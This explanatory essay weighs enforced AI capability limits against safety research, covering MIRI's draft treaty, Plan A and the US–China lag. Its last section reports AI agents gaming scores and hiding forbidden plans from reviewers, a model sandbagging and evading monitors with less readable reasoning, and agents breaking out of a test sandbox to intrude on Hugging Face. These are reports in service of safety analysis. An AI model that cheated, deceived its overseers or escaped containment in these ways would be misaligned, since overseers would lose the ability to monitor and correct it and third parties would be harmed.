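# Enforced limits on AI capabilities or progress in AI safety research: how the two policy goals compare, and what each does to the race between rivals

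## What are the two goals, and how do they differ?

A government that fears losing control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can pursue two broad goals. It can stop anyone within its reach from building systems above a set level of capability, or it can let capability grow and promote the research that would make powerful systems safe to build. A government can do both, and some people in this debate want that. But the goals differ in what they require of rivals. A limit that only one country obeys leaves the others free to build what it has given up, while a method for making AI safe is useful to whichever country adopts it. This difference matters most for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and on a smaller scale for companies competing within one country.

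Both goals respond to the fear of losing control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. This fear is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The research problem is called alignment. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call a system aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend.

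A capability ceiling is an enforced limit on how capable AI systems may become. Capability is hard to measure before a system exists, so many proposals cap an input instead, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second do about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days of continuous use. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would keep improving even under a cap below today's common usage, because training data and algorithms would still get better. A shared ceiling also needs verification, a way for each party to an agreement to check that the others are complying.

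Technical safety progress means better methods for making AI systems of a given capability behave as intended, and for checking that they do. It includes work on what a system is motivated to do, restrictions on what it could do if it went wrong, and tests for dangerous abilities. This progress doesn't require a treaty or a halt to AI development, but no one can guarantee that the results will arrive in time.

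### The safety range

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents a deliberately simple model that covers both goals. Carlsmith now works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself. In this model, each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. Development is safe while the frontier stays inside the range.

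Three factors decide whether the frontier stays within the range. Safety progress extends the range and makes safe development easier. Risk evaluation is how the developer learns where the frontier and the range are and where the next step would put them. Capability restraint means that one or more actors deliberately slow or stop development, which holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the range. A ceiling is the enforced form of restraint. Carlsmith compares the three factors to what explorers need in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. They have a heat-lamp that melts the slime and a weak flashlight for spotting it, and they need the self-control to wait for the lamp to melt the slime before walking on.

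To see how the factors trade off against each other, suppose a developer's frontier is at 100 points of capability and its safety range extends to 90, so the frontier is already 10 points beyond the range. The frontier grows by 15 points a year and the range by 5.

| Policy | Frontier growth per year | Safety range growth per year | Frontier after two years | Safety range after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
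| No change | 15 | 5 | 130 | 100 |
| Halt the frontier | 0 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed up safety alone | 15 | 20 | 130 | 130 |
| Some of each | 5 | 10 | 110 | 110 |

If nothing changes, the gap triples from 10 points to 30. Each of the other policies closes the original gap in two years, at five points a year, so in the model they are equally safe throughout. The halt gives up 30 points of capability. Relying on safety research alone gives up none, but the research has to go four times as fast. The developer also spends those two years running unsafe systems that are much more powerful than those it would have under a halt, and a failure at 120 points could do a lot more damage than a failure at 100.

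If the old growth rates return on the day the halt ends, the ten-point gap will be back within a year. In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith warns against picturing a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers a regime that sets a safety standard at each new level of capability and lets developers proceed when they meet it. Measurement errors matter too, because an evaluator who overestimates this developer's safety range by ten points would see no gap and recommend neither policy.

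A single number can't capture a system's capability, since a system can be superb at writing code and mediocre elsewhere, and safety is a matter of probability. Carlsmith accepts both points but thinks the picture still holds, because the task is still to stay out of unsafe regions. The bigger complication for a government is that every developer has its own frontier and its own range, so one cautious developer does not make the others safe.

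The two goals also lead to different end points in Carlsmith's model. He uses "victory" to mean avoiding loss of control while still getting the main benefits of superintelligence. He calls it "costly non-failure" when loss of control is avoided by giving up some of those benefits. A permanent limit on capabilities can achieve only costly non-failure. Victory requires safety progress, because the safety range must first expand to include superintelligence.

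### What kind of limit?

People who call for "a pause" may want quite different things, and much of the argument between them arises because they don't specify the details.

People who favor limits on capabilities may disagree about who should stop. A developer with a comfortable lead can use some of it for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This needs nobody's consent, but it can last only as long as the lead does. A developer can also drop out of the race and fall behind, though those still racing continue to create the danger. Joint restraint addresses that problem, but it requires a developer to agree on terms with a rival and check that the rival is keeping them.

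Supporters of a limit may disagree about how long it should last. Finke calls a condition that must hold before the parties raise the limit a relaxation condition, and one that ends the agreement altogether a termination condition. Some writers want humanity never to build AI above a certain level, so their limit would have neither condition. Finke finds that under most proposals the limit would eventually end, because broad limits also forgo benefits. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between "red-lighting" dangerous development and "green-lighting" it once it is safe enough, and he thinks a workable regime has to plan for both.

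They may also disagree about whether to limit the level of capability or the speed of its growth. A ceiling fixes the level, while pacing holds growth to a speed that safety research can match, with no fixed stopping point. In the invented example, a ceiling holds the frontier at 100, while a pacing rule might allow five points a year. A fixed cap on compute is partly both, since it limits the level of an input while capability keeps rising slowly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes pacing from a rule that is easily mistaken for it, which requires companies to hold finished models back for longer testing before release. Such a rule delays public access to new models but does not slow the growth of capability inside the company.

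### Who wants which

The best-known advocates of a ceiling first are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Carlsmith summarises their position as being that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment, and that the world should halt the development of advanced AI, use the time to enhance human intelligence, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. Yudkowsky has also expressed support for research into the inner workings of models, and Carlsmith is unsure how that fits with this position. The campaign group PauseAI also wants a halt, but primarily a mutual one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes its call for an international treaty that China would have to sign.

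People who put safety research first tend to doubt that a halt would help the research much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two reasons for this doubt. Findings about weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, so researchers need strong ones to study, and strong systems may be able to do alignment research themselves. Advocates of racing use the same reasons, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think they justify a race. *The Checklist*, by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, depends on the second reason. He expects that if adequate safeguards exist by the most dangerous stage, it will be because AI sped up the safety work beforehand. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) predicts many imperfect layers of defence rather than a single brilliant insight, with much of the work going on before and after deployment.

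Carlsmith wants both enforced limits and progress in safety research. He argues that even if AI systems end up doing most of the alignment research, it still matters how much time they have, so governments should at least "build the brakes". He rejects the idea that safety researchers should drop technical work and campaign for a ban. He accepts that this would make sense for someone confident that humanity survives only under a ban lasting several decades, but he is not confident of that, and he doubts that anyone could sustain such a ban.

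People who want neither goal fall into two camps. Some think loss of control is too far-fetched to justify the sacrifices needed to prevent it. Others accept that there is some danger but think losing to a rival would be worse, so they favour racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting more risk to avoid falling behind. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted.

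People do move between these positions. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the advocates of racing. By September 2026 he was calling for the industry to pace itself, but with the proviso that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead. Qian quotes and criticizes this proviso in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. On Amodei's view, the size of the lead determines how much restraint is possible without China's agreement.

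### How far ahead is the United States?

Chinese AI models are usually estimated to be about seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capabilities index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that the Chinese lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has put the lag at three to six months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that it could widen to as much as nine months, as export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) hamper Chinese companies.

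Some of the spread in estimates of the gap comes from method. New models arrive in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an older American one exactly. An analyst can compare it with the nearest American model above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that picking the nearest model over- or understates the gap. Release dates also bias the comparison. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk adds roughly two months to the American lead, a personal estimate.

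Other measures seem to show that the lead has almost gone. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026), based on scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in September 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on a different test at 3%, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

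These percentage differences mean very little because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no meaningful zero. By the standard rating formula, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Fortune (2026) puts the May 2023 scores at more than 1,300 against fewer than 1,000, which would put that rate at about 85% or higher. So Chinese models have come much closer to American ones in user preference. This is compatible with a seven-month lag on harder work, and a small difference in score can correspond to a short or long lag, depending on how fast scores on that test were rising.

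The American lead in compute is much larger, though estimates vary even more. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose figures ChinaTalk uses, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times the AI compute of the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Astral Codex Ten earlier used a factor of ten, and the AI Futures Project used five. From the factor of 16, the think tank calculates that the United States should be about 13 months ahead, and that distillation shortens this lead by about six and a half months. The remaining lead is close to the gap that Epoch measures. This agreement is encouraging, but there is little evidence for the distillation estimate.

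If the estimate is roughly right, Chinese companies erase about half of the natural American lead by following close behind. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would otherwise be 13 to 14 months, and infers that an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too. China's other advantages do little to change this for now. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that power cannot make up for missing advanced chips. TIME adds that the energy could become critical if China's stock of chips grows.

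Whether a seven-month lead is enough depends on how much safety progress a country could make in that time. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. With the invented numbers above, a leading developer that halts for seven months while its safety range grows by five points a year gains about three of the ten points it needs before its rival catches up. If research went four times as fast, it would gain nearly 12 points, slightly more than it needs. At the slower rate, it would need a lead more than three times as long, or a rival willing to stop as well.

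## What would an enforced ceiling require?

Rivals who agree to stop need definite terms, and most calls for a ban on superintelligence don't include them. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision was a global compute cap, which would ban the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. It didn't specify a threshold or say who would enforce the prohibition.

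A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented a complete draft treaty. Its four authors work at MIRI. Each of the treaty's fifteen articles comes with a commentary and historical precedents. The report appeared again in July 2026 in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on AI safety.

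The treaty's members promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction build it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the treaty sets limits well below it. The treaty treats anyone who exceeds those limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they were doing.

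### Counting computation

The main limits apply to the amount of compute that goes into a training run.

| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling, and the 100-day run on ten thousand chips described earlier would take 90 times the ceiling. Countries have agreed before to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

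Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability itself, but compute is the quantity a developer can estimate before training. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that outsiders can measure compute and that only a small number of companies have enough of it to matter. The hardware also comes through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. However, China has a growing supply chain of its own, so supply is less concentrated than this suggests.

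Compute is a poor stand-in for capability for several reasons, the best known being that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the treaty took effect would achieve what required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, which is about twice the compute used for DeepSeek's later model R1. The treaty therefore allows thresholds to be lowered over time and restricts research that improves algorithms.

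Post-training, or further training after a model's main run, can raise capability with less compute than training a new model. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, and no treaty can recall those copies. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is meant to stop people from making large changes to them. But a change that takes less than 10²² FLOP needs no permission, even if the underlying model is far above the ceiling.

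The thresholds also exclude compute used at run time, because Article II counts only computation that changes a model's parameters. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have got better answers from models by letting them compute for longer on each question. Inspectors could still watch the chips, but Scher and colleagues concede that checking what an existing model is being used for is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. A limit on training achieves less if more capable models are already in use when a treaty begins.

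### Who joins and who decides

The agreement would start with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that can admit other members. The remaining countries could join the agreement without a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is close to the seven-month lag that Epoch AI measures. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years, so Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join.

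Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed diplomatic status. It isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for AI.

Day to day, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training runs, classifies research and proposes new thresholds. In an emergency its Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Each Council member can veto the body's decisions.

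The Council can act only by consensus, so neither country can outvote the other. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's approval, and so does a finding that a country has broken the agreement. Read literally, the draft lets China and the United States each block inspections on their own territory, a problem the commentary does not resolve. A country that suspected a violation would have to fall back on its own intelligence agencies, which the treaty expects both countries to use, and on its right to act alone.

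### Finding the chips

A limit on training runs is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft covers every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power (the H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would fall under the rules. A cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which is the main reason for leaving smaller clusters unmonitored.

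Article V gives each country 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find all its larger clusters, bring them into declared facilities, and give the technical body a register of their locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. The country must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until the body certifies its destruction.

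Owners keep their chips, but those with small clusters may have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large data centres can stay where they are and admit inspectors.

An appendix sets a timetable for monitoring clusters by size. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The timetable allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100, which conflicts with the 120 days in Article V. The discrepancy matters because 100 chips can reach the prohibited level of training in 117 days.

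Inspectors monitor new chips from the factory until their installation at a declared site. A factory that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. The Council can also cap annual production, so that no country builds up a large stock and then leaves.

### One training run

Suppose an American company owns 500 H100s and wants to train a new general-purpose language model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The run would take about a week at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume. It would use 30 times the compute at which monitoring starts and a little under a third of the compute at which training is prohibited.

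The company first reports its chips to the American government, which enters them in the register. Under the appendix, a cluster of fewer than 1,000 chips must move into a consolidated facility. The technical body approves the transfer and its inspectors may watch it, but the company still owns the chips.

Before training starts, the government sends the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, and the body can refuse the run if its staff don't get enough access. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the facility to check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors have to approve the run in writing.

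Either side can refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline for the decision and does not limit the grounds for refusal. An inspector from China or the United States could therefore hold up the other country's products for commercial reasons.

If both sides approve, the week of training begins. The technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It may also test the finished model, mainly to check whether the thresholds are still low enough.

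Small changes to the plan would change the answer. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the ceiling, so the company would need an exemption, which the body can grant for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. If the company instead spent its original 3 × 10²³ FLOP on improving an old model, it would use three times the limit for post-training. If the code contained a method not on the approved list, the inspectors would have to refuse, and they might suspect that someone had been doing forbidden research.

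### The research ban

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. But they think a cap on compute would fail without such restrictions, because developers would reach the same capabilities with fewer chips, and eventually with consumer computers.

Article VIII covers research on general training methods that would make models far more capable or far cheaper to train, on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body classes this research as either controlled, which can continue under monitoring, or banned, which members may not fund, teach, publish or host. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

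There may be few enough researchers to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

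The closest precedent for a ban on publishing machine-learning research is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. Courts have not settled whether this is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. A 1979 case might have done so, but the government dropped it. Such a ban would probably face the same challenge from many more people.

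The restrictions would also affect safety research. A new alignment technique may change how a model is trained, and nobody could try such a technique above 10²² FLOP until the technical body added it to the approved list. Researchers could keep studying existing large models but couldn't build stronger ones to learn from, which would matter if findings about weak systems don't carry over to strong ones. Scher and colleagues call the alternative, having AI systems do much of the alignment research, an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that people may not be able to trust or control them well enough to use their work.

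### Outsiders and violators

A country that stays out of the agreement would lose most of its access to AI hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, and they would need the technical body's authorisation to sell it other advanced chips. It could still rent remote access to monitored chips in member countries, though members could cut off that access too. The main reward for joining would be permission to own and make AI chips.

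A member that faces a complaint from another has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

Article XII applies when a member has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is breaking the limits to build superintelligence. The member should normally try trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project with a cyber attack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews whether the action is necessary and proportionate.

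Although many treaties leave such threats unstated, Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. They cite the Stuxnet cyber attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran did not, so a promise not to retaliate would give either country little protection if it struck the other's data centres.

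A country may withdraw from the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that time it must remove its covered chips and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it can still be attacked afterwards if it starts building superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that such rules may not hold. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

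### How Plan A differs

A plan published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project would let AI become much more capable before stopping its progress. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), six people wrote the plan, including Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* calls it Plan A and presents it through a story about the years to 2040, which is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't intervened.

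*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a timetable in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it depends above all on a joint system for regulating AI.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
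|---|---|---|
| Where the limit falls | 10²⁴ FLOP, below the leading models of 2025 | The level of top human experts, in 2035 |
| Research on better methods | Monitored or banned | Continues in the open |
| Last resort | Sabotage or military force against AI hardware | Each side can destroy the other's compute |
| Planned end | No date | 2040 |

The two groups disagree most about when to stop. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones. Governments would need these controls for any AI that could do much of the work of AI research, as a system at the level of top human experts presumably could. Larsen and his co-authors reject a complete and permanent pause, which they call Plan S. *Executive summary*, a reader's account of their plan, describes their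 aim as a slowdown that still advances research on aligning and controlling AI. Gradual progress would also give safety researchers stronger systems to study, which the MIRI ceiling would not.

They also take opposite approaches to research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes Plan A's requirement that developers do their research in the open, arguing that people could then learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. Open research would also make it harder for one country to gain a secret lead. But everyone, including people outside the agreement, would learn of any method that greatly reduced the need for chips, an outcome the MIRI research ban is meant to prevent.

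A third disagreement concerns what happens if the deal fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a race after a collapse would be much faster and more dangerous than one without any deal. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. If it would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster race is hardly worse. But if a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, with a 10% risk of extinction, the plan could cause an explosive race that would otherwise have been avoided.

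Plan A addresses this problem through mutually assured compute destruction, in which either country can destroy the other's compute if it accepts the loss of its own. The MIRI draft has a milder form of the same problem because it leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country without chips or factories might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others far more time to intervene, but they keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI.

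Plan A is also less specific about who decides what. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how to make compute visible and how to deter cheating but contains no decision procedures. The MIRI draft has such procedures, though they would let either country block an inspection. Other critics reject the premise behind both schemes. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

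### Political will

Scher and colleagues do not expect any government to sign their treaty soon. They write that the political will does not exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. They acknowledge that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, everyone would forgo some benefits of better AI, and inspections could expose secrets. They also acknowledge that the power to monitor chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think a race to superintelligence is the greater danger to freedom.

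MIRI's *Summary* replies that political will often seems to be missing until a crisis or a surge of public support suddenly produces it. MIRI also describes a gradual route to the treaty, in which the two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. They then open secure lines between officials, tell each other about their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. They start negotiating binding limits only after that.

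This gradual route is hard to reconcile with the authors' own view that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but could become less effective as capabilities or development methods advance. Years of confidence-building would leave time for those advances and for chips to spread to more places. The authors call their numerical limits best guesses that need further study. A treaty signed several years from now might need lower training thresholds than the 2025 draft, and much closer control over how people use existing models.

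Plan A doesn't begin until 2029, which leaves more time to build support for it. The AI Futures Project claims only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

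## Is safety research keeping up with capabilities?

Neither MIRI's treaty nor Plan A is likely to take effect soon, so avoiding loss of control depends mostly on safety research and companies' voluntary restraint. If the research went well enough, governments would never need to limit AI capabilities.

For that to happen, developers would need methods that work on the next generation of systems, because a method that works only on today's models leaves the frontier outside the safety range as soon as a better model arrives. Before relying on a new system, they would also need evidence that the methods work. Every leading developer would have to use the methods, in its laboratories as well as in its products, since one careless company could cause the disaster that the others had avoided. The results of 2026 are fairly encouraging about methods, less so about evidence, and worse about adoption.

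### Machines that do alignment research

Human alignment researchers are scarce, so AI companies hope that AI can do much of the work. OpenAI once planned to build a human-level automated alignment researcher, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. In early 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

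A broader test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants).

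For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each could see what the others had tried. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

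The score on each test was the share of the remaining gap that training closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 84% on a test has closed 60% of its gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by mastering two tests and ignoring a third.

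Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an open-source tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people on seven of the faults. They paid 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working that long would cost about $130 at the reported rate of about $4 an hour each, not counting the training chips. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

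The comparison favored the agents. Nobody could revise a human idea after seeing its score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Anthropic's chart for deception shows agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that the best human closed about two-thirds of the gap. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest. They also found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that agents didn't need much guidance on problems of this kind.

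The repaired models had only two to seven billion parameters, which is tiny compared with frontier models. Another experiment came closer to the problem of aligning the next generation. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full procedure. However, the 65% is based on the Petri score that Sonnet was trying to raise, whereas the main experiment had kept Petri back as an independent test. The two models are also only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the result is little evidence of what would happen with a large jump in ability.

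The study's blog version has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is fairer, since agents can't work on a fault that nobody has a test for. Chen and colleagues also suggest that alignment might fall behind even if it keeps improving, because capability research usually gets quicker feedback and automation may therefore speed it up more. At half an hour per experiment, one agent can run at most 96 experiments in 48 hours, but if a fault appeared only after two days of continuous work, the agent could run only one in that time.

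The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, though none of these became a reported result. In most cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Another copy of Opus 4.8 found these cases by reading the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model's misbehaviour still tends to show in its reasoning, but says this might not be true of future models.

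### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor in this way but safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of the company's own measures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope and much harder to trick into harmful behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

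Halving the rate of misbehaviour doesn't necessarily halve the danger. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, so a single failure could do more damage. If customers also gave it twice as many tasks, the number of failures would be the same as before.

The same overview reports that Astra's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, is less useful to monitors than Sol's was. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model card calls the drop in monitorability "substantial". If the simulation's flags came from a monitor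 that relied on this text, part of the improvement might only mean that Astra reveals less.

OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Still, the company had reason to expect trouble. According to Gizmodo, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

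Astra also uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers of the network several times, so a model can do more computation without producing text. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to forgo efficiency gains that its competitors get.

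### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had directed them to do this. Agents that should have worked separately found ways to communicate and work together, although some refused to take part. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents four days after Hugging Face made it public.

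OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour mainly to reward hacking, because the agents were looking for ways to cheat on their tests. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced reward hacking in a two-billion-parameter model, but the study didn't test whether such repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to OpenAI's model, and the training then reinforced it.

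OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the incident, but it used them for its products and hadn't extended all of them to internal tests. It later found that running the model with the instructions and software from its products could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. It also estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But staff had already studied what went wrong by then, and the estimate relies on the kind of readable reasoning that Astra provides less of.

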